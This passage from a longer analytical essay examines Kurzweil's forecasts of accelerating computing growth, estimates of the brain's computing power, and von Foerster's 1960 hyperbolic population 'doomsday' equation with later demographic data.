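That comparison may be too harsh. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that his figures for 2000 onwards assumed a type of calculation used in neural networks, which he thought was at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculation. If the later data count conventional calculations, that difference could explain the whole gap. It would not explain the slower growth since 2005 if Kurzweil measured both ends of that period the same way.

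Other estimates are less favourable to him. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* mentions analyses with doubling times of two to three years, which would mean only a 64-fold to 512-fold increase over eighteen years. The post defends Kurzweil's curve, adding a recent graphics processor to the original chart and concluding that the trend continued through 2023. However, the formula rises by 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023. On a chart covering that range, a hundredfold shortfall would take up less than a tenth of the height, so a point several years behind the curve could still look close to it.

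Kurzweil's description of the data has also changed. In 2001, he emphasised that the points did not form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. In his 2024 book, he describes the trend on a chart starting in 1939 as "a roughly straight line", which means ordinary exponential growth. His doubling time of sixteen months is fairly close to the nineteen months that Nordhaus's average implies for 1940 to 2001, though the two men used different measures. The simplest reading is that growth became much faster around the middle of the twentieth century and has since stayed at roughly the same rate.

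### A knee that always seems recent

Computing has improved enormously even without a double exponential, and Kurzweil's claim about the knee requires only an ordinary exponential. But the knee is hard to date. In September 2005, Amit Patel, who blogs as amitp, objected that the knee always seems recent because it moves forward with the last date on the chart. He quoted Jurvetson, who had made the same point.

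Jurvetson publishes updated versions of Kurzweil's price-performance chart and believes that progress is accelerating. In steve.blog's *The Moore's Law Update* (2024), he writes that we are on the cusp of breathtaking advances, but adds that "it should always feel that way". People can therefore accept Kurzweil's data without accepting that the present is a turning point.

Some of Patel's readers defended Kurzweil. One said Kurzweil was describing the knee on his own charts, which he had drawn to show the period that interested him. This is true but does not help with forecasting, since charting a different period would move the knee. A second reader suggested that the knee is the point where a technology starts to affect most people's daily lives, but admitted that this was hard to define precisely and a shaky basis for prediction.

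Kurzweil gave a similar defence in 2006, in his reply to Kelly's essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kelly had objected that someone on a smooth exponential always seems to be approaching a take-off. Kurzweil agreed that the curve is smooth and "looks the same everywhere", but argued that it is explosive once it reaches "transformative levels".

Kurzweil's example was the internet. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, also in three doublings. This growth looked the same on a logarithmic chart but had much larger consequences.

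This reply is a good but limited answer, and it changes the claim from one about the shape of the curve to one about reference levels. Eighty million computers can support businesses and services that 80,000 cannot, however someone draws the chart. But each consequence depends on a different level. Email becomes useful when enough colleagues have it, while a national online bank needs millions of customers. Kurzweil doesn't specify a level at which technology as a whole becomes transformative, so his general claim about the knee still has no definite date.

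Kelly's objection is clearest in the chart of major evolutionary and technological steps that he and Kurzweil argued about. Its horizontal axis counts years before the present on a logarithmic scale, and the gap between steps shrinks roughly in proportion to the time left before the present. If the pattern is extended, the gap reaches zero today. Someone who found the same pattern a century later would have the gap reach zero then. Kurzweil rejected the extension and said the chart showed only that change had sped up.

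He also told Kelly that the Singularity resembles the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which an outside observer cannot see. Whether this answers the objection depends on what limits the observer's view. If people can foresee change only up to a certain number of doublings, the horizon moves forward with them and stays the same distance away. Kurzweil more often compares technology with unenhanced humans, whose intelligence he regards as effectively fixed. A fixed human ability could serve as a reference level that a growing technology could cross on a particular date.

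### Logistic curves and new paradigms

The physicist Theodore Modis questioned whether the exponential would continue at all. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he took *The Singularity Is Near* seriously but accused it of lacking scientific rigour. He complained, among other things, that Kurzweil and writers like him do not define their terms precisely or estimate their uncertainties. His main objection to the forecast, as summarised in the Stanford University student project *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), is that growth that first looks exponential turns out in countless cases to follow a logistic curve.

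Modis also fitted a logistic curve to milestones in the history of the universe, which he had compiled from thirteen sources, including his own list. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he concluded that technology had reached the peak of its curve around 1990. If so, important milestones should now be getting rarer. His result depends on which events count as milestones, just as Kurzweil's years of progress depend on which count as paradigm shifts.

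Kurzweil had already answered the general objection in his 2001 essay. He agreed that every particular technology follows an S-curve, but argued that engineers move to a new paradigm when the old one nears its limit. Computing had gone from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth of these paradigms. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

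A series of S-curves can produce exponential growth in the long run, but only if new paradigms arrive at a steady pace. Suppose each one raises the ceiling on performance tenfold and arrives ten years after the last. Performance grows tenfold per decade, doubling about every three years on average. If new paradigms take twenty years to arrive, the average doubling time is six years. If each takes longer to arrive than the one before, the overall growth rate falls, even though every new paradigm improves quickly at first.

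Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, accepts that one S-curve can follow another but says that periods of slow growth separate them, so he rules out runaway exponential trends up to the middle of the century. Kurzweil's own charts of memory and communications show some levelling off between paradigms, so the two disagree about how long the slow periods last and how large the next gain will be. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil acknowledged that anyone who extends an exponential trend must check that suitable paradigms are available and will not saturate.

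Recent hardware gives his answer some support. steve.blog's *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) describes how the lead in computing per dollar passed from general-purpose processors to graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once, and then to chips designed specifically for neural networks. The trend continued through both changes. But all three are integrated circuits, so the changes occurred within Kurzweil's fifth paradigm and do not show that a sixth has replaced it.

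Modis and Kurzweil could not have settled the question by fitting curves to early data, because a logistic curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential and its ceiling has little effect until growth nears it. The table compares an exponential that doubles in every unit of time with two logistic curves that start with nearly the same value and doubling time but have ceilings of a thousand and a million.

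| Time | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.94 | 8.00 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 8,125 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

If E is the value of the exponential and K is the logistic curve's ceiling, the logistic curve has the value N = E / (1 + E/K). Dividing by E gives N/E = 1 / (1 + E/K), which equals 1 − N/K. So a logistic curve at 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential, and at 10% it is 10% below.

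If the measurements are uncertain by 10%, the slowdown will be hard to see until the curve has reached about a tenth of its ceiling. That is only about three doubling times before the inflection point at half the ceiling. If the data are uncertain by a factor of two, the logistic curve doesn't differ from the exponential by that much until the inflection point. More data from the early part of the curve would help average out random errors, but would still be of little use in estimating the ceiling.

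This makes forecasts of when growth will end unreliable too. At time 3, the two logistic curves differ by less than 1%, although one ceiling is a thousand times the other. A small error in the data could therefore change the estimated ceiling enormously. Someone who assumes a curve must be logistic still needs other evidence, such as a physical limit or a market size, to say where it will level off.

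Cook points out in *Trying to fit exponential data* that the uncertainty in a straight line fitted on a logarithmic axis grows linearly as the line is extended, and therefore grows exponentially in the original units. Kurzweil's doubling times illustrate this effect. A quantity that doubles every twelve months grows about 262,000-fold in eighteen years, while one that doubles every sixteen months grows about 11,600-fold. A four-month difference in doubling time therefore changes the result by a factor of more than 20.

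## The chessboard, the lily pond and the computing power of a brain

The best defence of the knee is that a smooth exponential can cross a level that matters, but this defence works only if someone can specify the level. Kurzweil and other forecasters have proposed several, including the middle of a chessboard, the area of a lake and the computing power of a human brain.

### The second half of the chessboard

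As Kurzweil told the story in 2001, the inventor of chess asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first 32 squares hold about 4 billion grains, roughly the crop of one large field, and the emperor starts to take notice. All 64 squares hold 18 million trillion grains, which bankrupts him in one version. Kurzweil added that computing was about halfway across the board, with slightly more than 32 doublings since the first programmable computers of the Second World War.

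In their book *Race Against the Machine*, MIT professor Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-author Andrew McAfee put the halfway line of the chessboard at 2006, though they said the date was impossible to determine precisely. Their calculation, in the excerpt published with WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012), starts in 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis made information technology a category of business investment. It assumes a doubling every 18 months, so 32 doublings take 48 years. They described Google's self-driving cars and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson as early products of the second half.

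The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Gordon Moore first estimated in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every year, but by the mid-1970s he had revised this to every two years.

| Start of the count | Doubling time | End of the 32nd doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1 year | 1990 |
| 1958 | 18 months | 2006 |
| 1958 | 2 years | 2022 |
| 1900 | Shrinking, as in Kurzweil's 2001 formula | 1978 |

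Even an exact count would not make the halfway line special, because every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. The fifth square has 16 grains and the first four have 15 in total, just as the 33rd has 4,294,967,296 and the first 32 have 4,294,967,295.

Where the halfway line falls depends on the size of the board, much as where the knee appears on a chart depends on the last year plotted. International draughts uses a board with 100 squares, so its second half starts on square 51, 18 doublings later than on a chessboard. Using that board would move Brynjolfsson and McAfee's date from 2006 to 2033.

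The last square of the board has no special significance for computing either. According to *THE PROPHET*, The New Republic's profile of Kurzweil, computing power has multiplied 20 quadrillion times in 80 years. That is about 54 doublings, which would put computing on the 55th square. At one doubling every sixteen months, it would reach the last square about twelve years later and then keep doubling, since the number of squares doesn't limit computing.

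The story's real reference levels lie away from the halfway line. One is the amount of rice the emperor can get, because he goes bankrupt when his debt exceeds it, but nobody telling the story says how much that is. Another is the planet's area. At Kurzweil's figure of ten grains to the square inch, the rice would cover the Earth, oceans included, on the 63rd square, about thirty squares past the halfway line.

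Brynjolfsson and McAfee had better evidence in the same chapter. In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving in traffic as an example of work that computers could not easily take over. That year, the best vehicle in a 150-mile driverless race across the Mojave Desert did not complete eight miles. In October 2010, Google announced that its cars had driven more than 1,000 miles without human involvement, and more than 140,000 with only minor help.

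Driving in traffic is a meaningful threshold that does not depend on how a chart is drawn. But counting doublings on the chessboard could not have predicted when cars would reach it. At 18 months per doubling, computers improved sixteenfold between 2004 and 2010, but nobody had shown that the cars of 2004 needed a sixteenfold improvement. Google's engineers also relied on detailed maps, radar and laser sensors.

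### The lily pond and the internet

Kurzweil used a better parable in 2005, in which lily pads on a lake double in number every few days. The owner sees they cover less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday. He returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and his fish dead. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, so a lake that is full today was 0.8% covered seven doublings ago.

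The lake's area is a proper reference level because it exists whether or not anyone draws a chart, and the fish die when the pads cover it. The owner could have worked out the date of full coverage from the current coverage and the doubling time. If he had misjudged the area by a factor of two, his date would have been off by one doubling time, or a few days.

The pads take the same time to double at 1% coverage as at any other point. The frightening outcome is that they cover the whole pond, at which point growth has to stop. Real plants would probably slow down earlier as they crowded each other, making the curve closer to a logistic one. The parable is a good warning about how little time a small percentage can leave, but it does not support the idea that growth becomes explosive past a threshold.

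The internet, Kurzweil's example, did keep growing. By the figures he gave in 2001, it quadrupled in two years in the 1980s, to 80,000 nodes (connected computers), without the general public noticing. A decade later it quadrupled in two years again, to 80 million nodes, and the effect was conspicuous.

The level in this case is the point at which the public notices the network. That is vague, but on a fast exponential it still gives a fairly narrow range of dates. If one person puts the level at a million nodes and another at ten million, their dates differ by just over three years at one doubling a year. The choice of observer matters more. Engineers who ran the network in the 1980s could hardly have missed its growth, so for them the knee came much earlier.

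### How much computing does a brain do?

The human brain seems to offer a much more stable threshold than public notice, since its abilities barely change from one decade to the next. If its work could be expressed in calculations per second, forecasters could extend the trend in computing prices to find the year when that much computing would cost $1,000. The roboticist Hans Moravec and Kurzweil both did this.

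In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec expected a $1,000 machine to reach that level in the 2020s.

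Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer with about a thirtieth of that power. The figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec thought plausible. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

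In 2001, Kurzweil instead based his estimate on connections, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy this much computing power around 2023, although elsewhere in the same essay he gave a date of around 2020 for personal computers. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he used 10^16 calculations per second for reproducing what each region of the brain does, and kept the date of 2023. He estimated that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10^19, a thousand times more.

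*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough of these studies and the least certain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The first scales up from a part of the brain whose function computers can imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. The second models the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper bound, and the fourth is based on how much information the brain's parts exchange.

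Carlsmith found 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second a plausible range for matching the human brain. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. He gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, partly because it differs from the rest of the brain. He did not forecast when a $1,000 machine would have this much computing power.

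| Estimate | Operations per second | Forecast date for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | About 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 (10^19 for every neuron in detail) | About 2023 for 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 probably enough | None |

Some of these estimates count instructions and others count arithmetical operations. The two are not quite the same, but the difference is small compared with the gaps between the estimates.

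The brain's computing power may be fixed, but estimates of it have changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his estimate was 10^12 in the 1970s, when he compared the brain's switching operations with those of computer circuits. It rose to 10^13 in the 1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and to 10^14 in the 1990s, when he scaled up by volume instead.

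His forecast date moved much further, from the mid-1980s to about 2030, mainly because he changed the budget. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, costing a few billion dollars. Later he asked when a $1,000 computer would be powerful enough. Raising the estimate of the brain a hundredfold adds fewer than seven doublings to the wait, while cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 adds more than twenty. The reference level therefore depends on the choice of $1,000 as much as on the estimate of the brain.

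### How far an error moves the date

Kurzweil argued that uncertainty about the brain's computing power hardly matters, because estimates that are wrong by orders of magnitude shift the date by only "a relatively small number of years". His reasoning is sound if computing keeps improving quickly. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, and in his 2001 formula the doubling time falls below a year, so going from 10^16 to 10^19 takes less than nine years, from 2023 to about 2031.

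At slower rates, the same step takes much longer. The table starts from 10^14 operations per second for $1,000 in 2023, roughly where Letters from Prometheus put Kurzweil's own data. It uses doubling times of sixteen months, from his 2024 book, and two to three years, from less favourable analyses.

| Level | Doubling every 16 months | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |
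| 10^16 | 2032 | 2036 | 2043 |
| 10^17 | 2036 | 2043 | 2053 |
| 10^19 | 2045 | 2056 | 2073 |

A thousandfold error therefore moves the date by 13, 20 or 30 years. Errors in the doubling time matter more for the higher levels, because they build up with every doubling. Letters from Prometheus is more pessimistic than most of the table and gives 10^15 to 10^16 as the most likely result for 2045.

### Has computing reached the level of a brain?

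Moravec's price trend held up well for a long time. His graph, extended to 2015, implied a price of about $1 for a billion operations per second. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, estimated the actual price at about $3. A factor of three is between one and two doublings, which is a small error for a forecast made in the 1990s.

Extending the table's starting figure by three years puts $1,000 of computing in 2026 at roughly two to five times 10^14 operations per second. As an independent starting point, Carlsmith noted that in 2020 a V100 chip did about 10^14 operations per second and cost around $10,000, or 10^13 for $1,000. At the same growth rates, this would have reached between 4 × 10^13 and 2 × 10^14 by 2026. Both ranges are extrapolated from older prices, but both are near Moravec's level and below Carlsmith's 10^15 and Kurzweil's 10^16.

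Even this is uncertain, because Kurzweil's later prices may leave out the cheaper neural-network calculations that his forecast assumed. If so, $1,000 may already buy his 10^16. The lake owner could see whether the pads had covered the water, but three years after Kurzweil's date, people can still argue about whether computing power has matched a brain's.

Large computers passed these levels earlier. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion including development, could do 4 × 10^17 operations per second by 2020. This exceeds the range that Carlsmith found plausible and all of Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates except Kurzweil's figure for simulating every neuron in detail. No artificial intelligence had the general abilities of a person when Fugaku reached this speed.

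None of the three would have expected hardware alone to be enough. Kurzweil called it "a necessary but not sufficient condition". According to a list of his forecasts in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020, and machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence in 2030. He now expects human-level AI in 2029, so that forecast cannot be judged yet.

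Moravec and his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed about how much hardware matters. McCarthy believed that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought that programs improved when researchers got faster machines. He pointed out in 1998 that programs able to read most printed text began to appear when ordinary computers reached 10 million instructions per second, and that programs able to learn unusual typefaces followed at 100 million.

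The progress of AI since then fits Moravec's view better than McCarthy's. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil points to systems that write essays, pass bar exams and turn plain instructions into computer code. But these systems do not show that the $1,000 threshold was the important one. A neural network has to be trained first, which takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

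Moravec had assumed that nobody would devote a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitating one person, so AI research would have to wait for cheap computers. By 2020, according to a source Carlsmith quotes, training a leading system could cost $100 million. A trained network can be copied, so developers can spread that cost over many users. The level that mattered for these systems was probably the amount of computing a large company could afford for training, which differs from Moravec's level and has a different date.

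### What happens after the crossing

Kurzweil dates the Singularity by when computing capacity reaches a certain level. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument: in the 2040s, the computing capacity that people produce each year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, and this will transform human capability. The comparison with human intelligence gives the level some meaning, but the factor of a billion is a choice. With a factor of a million, the date would come ten doublings earlier, and with a factor of one, thirty doublings earlier.

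He also claimed in 2001 that a computer which reaches human intelligence "will necessarily soar past it", because machines can copy what they have learned to other machines at once and electronic circuits are much faster than neurons. This could be true without any change in the growth rate. If computing power doubles every sixteen months, a machine equal to one brain would be followed about thirteen years later by one equal to a thousand brains. That would matter enormously to the people living through it, even though the growth would still be a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

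Growth would speed up only if the machines made the next improvements come sooner than people already do. A computer that matches a brain might do that if enough copies work on designing computers and a shortage of designers is limiting progress. It might make little difference if the limit is the time needed to build new factories or run slow experiments. The date when $1,000 buys a certain number of operations per second is the same in both cases.

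## The 1960 equation that put infinite population at 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They argued that the human population had a feedback loop of this kind, in which each increase made the next one come sooner, and they fitted a formula in which the number of people becomes infinite late in 2026.

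The paper is a useful test case because it gives a definite population formula that can be checked against more than sixty years of later data.

### The argument and the formula

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their numbers level off along a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans could escape this because they communicate, which lets them cooperate and act almost as a single player in a game against nature. A larger population could then protect itself better, so its percentage growth rate should rise with its size.

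Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot assumed that the percentage growth rate is proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a number they estimated from data. The solution is N = K / (T − t)^k, where K is a constant, t is the current date and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. If k is 1, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, and the curve is an ordinary hyperbola.

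The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the values of K, T and k that fitted them best. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%. The authors had not fixed k in advance, so its closeness to 1 is striking.

The formula divides 179 billion by the number of years left before the asymptote, raised to the power 0.99. In 1960, 66.87 years were left, which gives a population of 2.79 billion. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it is 1.5% a year in 1960, 3% with 33 years left and 99% with one year left.

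The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the fitted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, *Time* magazine reported soon afterwards that he did not expect an infinite population. The paper's subtitle also made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years.

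Von Foerster wanted people to prevent that outcome. According to the paper's best-known line, our great-great-grandchildren would otherwise be "squeezed to death". He proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, as a thermostat holds a temperature, and suggested heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one way to do it.

### The growth rate changed first

The table compares the formula with estimates from the United Nations' 2024 revision. The growth columns show average annual rates over the previous ten years. The last column shows when a curve with the same exponent, 0.99, would reach infinity, based on the actual growth rate in the middle of each decade.

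| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth in the formula | Actual growth | Asymptote date implied by actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | – | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2014 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2028 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 2040 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 2063 |
| 2010 | 10.91 | 7.02 | 4.6% | 1.3% | 2082 |
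| 2020 | 26.56 | 7.89 | 8.9% | 1.2% | 2100 |

The formula's population figures were fairly accurate for more than thirty years. They were too low until the mid-1990s and only 12% too high in 2000. By 2020, the formula gave more than three times the actual population.

Actual growth fell below the rate implied by the formula in the mid-1970s, about twenty years before the population itself fell below the curve. In 1968, the formula implied growth of 1.7% a year, while the population was growing by about 2.1%. In 1985, the formula implied 2.4%, but actual growth had slowed to about 1.8%. The population stayed above the curve for those two decades because fast growth in the 1960s had put it ahead.

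Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was accurate, since there were about 8% more people than the formula gave. But by then the formula required growth of 2.5% a year, well above the actual rate, and comparing only the population totals would not have shown this.

Sources differ slightly on when the population lost its lead over the equation's prediction. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts it around 1993, halfway to doomsday. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that the population was still ahead at the halfway point, which he put at 1994. With the UN's current estimates, the curves cross in 1994 or 1995.

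The implied asymptote date in the last column shows the change most clearly. It would have stayed the same if the population had remained on a hyperbola, and moved ten years later each decade if growth had been exponential. It moved more than ten years later in every decade after the 1960s, so growth was already slower than exponential.

A forecaster in 1980 would have had less certain data and only one decade of slower growth, which might have been temporary. By 1990, there had been two such decades, and the gap between the growth rates was much larger than in 1980.

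### Why a date that ignores the axes can still be wrong

Unlike a knee, the asymptote date does not depend on how the chart is drawn. Counting people in thousands, for example, changes the constant K but not the date, 2026.87. However, the population would become infinite on that date only if it kept following the curve, and redrawing the chart cannot show whether the population will do so.

The date also depends on which data the forecaster uses. Yakovenko fitted a closely related curve to population data from 1700 to 2000, and it reaches infinity in 2030, near the original date. The data from 10,000 BCE to 1700 fit a slower curve, which reaches infinity in 3130. He estimates that the speed of growth at a given population roughly quadrupled around 1700, and he attributes this to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels.

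Yakovenko's figures cast doubt on a claim in the 1960 paper. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the population evidence available to each. That suggests a single law whose date could be estimated more accurately over time. By Yakovenko's figures, however, someone using data from before 1700 would have been about 1,100 years out, because the process later changed, which moved the date.

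The predicted date also depends on the exponent. Yakovenko describes work by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried asymptote dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. The best exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively, all fairly close to 1, so a later date can fit almost the same history if the curve has a slightly different shape.

People also cannot reproduce arbitrarily fast. Population growth is the birth rate minus the death rate, so it cannot exceed the birth rate even if nobody dies. In 1960 there were roughly 35 births a year per thousand people, which caps growth at 3.5% unless the birth rate rises. The formula passes that rate around 1998. By 2023, it would require every woman of childbearing age to have more than one baby a year.

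Critics could have done the first of these calculations in 1960. They would have found that, unless birth rates rose, the population had to fall below the curve decades before the asymptote, though they could not have used the calculation to predict when growth would slow.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, point out another difference between the equation and real population growth. Hyperbolic formulas assume that growth is continuous, so each addition contributes to further growth immediately. If growth happens in steps, such as generations, the total can increase explosively but is finite after every step. The formula reaches infinity because it treats the steps as infinitely short.

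### Objections and replies

The paper attracted immediate attention. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* described von Foerster as the latest person to predict human extinction, but one who used scholarly equations instead of a mystical vision. The comic strip *Pogo* ran a series about the paper, and in 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited the equation to a Canadian parliamentary committee.

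*Science* printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as SciTechDaily recounts. Critics objected that the model gave too little weight to practical limits on population growth, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Von Foerster's group combined fertility and mortality, which demographers usually forecast separately, into one growth rate and fitted it to the long-run trend.

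The authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes a 2026 essay in *Science* in which the economist Javier Birchenall writes that the hyperbolic growth model consistently predicted population better than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation into the 1980s, usually without questioning it.

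The critics were right about the limits, but their usual methods gave worse short-term forecasts. A formula can forecast well for twenty years even if its asymptote is unrealistic. The hyperbola did well partly because it rises slowly at first. In the 1970s, it differed little from an exponential growing at just under 2% a year.

Birchenall thinks the authors mistook a temporary demographic pattern for a universal law. In his example, an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic period, when people first took up farming, would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

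He also calculates that if the world's population shrank at Japan's current rate of natural decline, 0.77% a year, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. A steady decline at that rate would actually leave about two million people, so the calculation must involve something that the press reports omit. He uses the example to argue that current birth rates are no more permanent than the growth rates of 1960.

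### The date in the news

As the date approached, newspapers returned to the paper, and some described the predicted growth as exponential, including Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) and UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). Exponential growth would not produce that date, because an exponential never reaches infinity. At a constant 2% a year, the 3 billion people of 1960 would have become about 11 billion by 2026.

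Canal 26 (2026) better describes the date as the point where the equation stops giving a physically reasonable result. The Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* puts the actual population at about 8.3 billion. It also quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster's picture was right at the very moment it stopped being right. The population growth rate hit its all-time peak in the early 1960s, but nobody knew this at the time.

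Forecasters now disagree about when the population will peak. Origo cites the UN's projection of a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084. Yakovenko predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, by bending his hyperbola away from its asymptote. His figure looks too low if there are already 8.3 billion people. He used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's, but the difference seems too small to make his prediction plausible when the peak is only four years away.

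### Why the growth rate fell

A change that demographers call the demographic transition ended hyperbolic growth. In a poor agricultural society, birth and death rates are both high, so the population grows slowly. Better food, hygiene and medicine then reduce deaths, especially among children, but families still have many babies, so the population grows quickly until birth rates fall too.

Much of the acceleration that von Foerster fitted came from falling death rates. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer quoted by Tiroler Tageszeitung, explains that this could not continue once child mortality was low, because few deaths remained to prevent. Meanwhile, people began to want fewer children, and in surveys across most of the world they now say they want about two.

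Ediev thinks humanity therefore already had the "peoplo-stat" that von Foerster wanted. The authors had called for the birth rate to fall by about half, and IBTimes UK reports that it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The fall came mostly from families' own choices, not a worldwide plan, so it does not make the forecast correct, but the condition in the subtitle did fail in roughly the way the authors had hoped.

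### More people, more ideas

Ediev also thinks the formula may have captured a real feedback loop, in which larger populations produce more knowledge, which helps more people survive. The economist Michael Kremer turned this idea into a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions. If A is the level of technology and N the population, then A grows at a percentage rate of gN, where g is a constant.

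He combined this with the English economist Thomas Malthus's assumption that when technology improves, people have more surviving children until income per person is back at subsistence level. Land is fixed, so output is A × N^α, where α is below 1, and output per person is A / N^(1−α). Output per person stays constant only if N^(1−α) grows as fast as A, so the population's growth rate is gN / (1 − α), which is proportional to N.

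This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 1, close to the 0.99 that von Foerster found. Neither assumption alone would produce it. Without new ideas, the fixed amount of land would stop the population from growing, and with a fixed population, technology would grow only exponentially. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, likewise observes that in Kremer's model, factors that cannot produce a singularity separately can do so together.

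Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back a million years and found that growth rates had risen roughly in proportion to population until recent decades. He also looked at regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. The model implies that larger regions should have developed faster because they could support more inventors. By about 1500, the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.

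The regional comparison is useful because it does not depend on fitting a curve to one history, but it includes very few regions, and they differed in more than size. The long-run data are also rough, and other patterns may fit them. The break Yakovenko found around 1700 suggests that the strength of the loop changed. The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few eras of exponential growth with jumps between them.

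The demographic transition broke the loop at Malthus's step. Technology continued to improve, but families used the gains to live better instead of having more children, so new ideas no longer made the population grow faster. Kremer included this in his model by letting population growth fall once incomes are high enough.

### Roodman's projection

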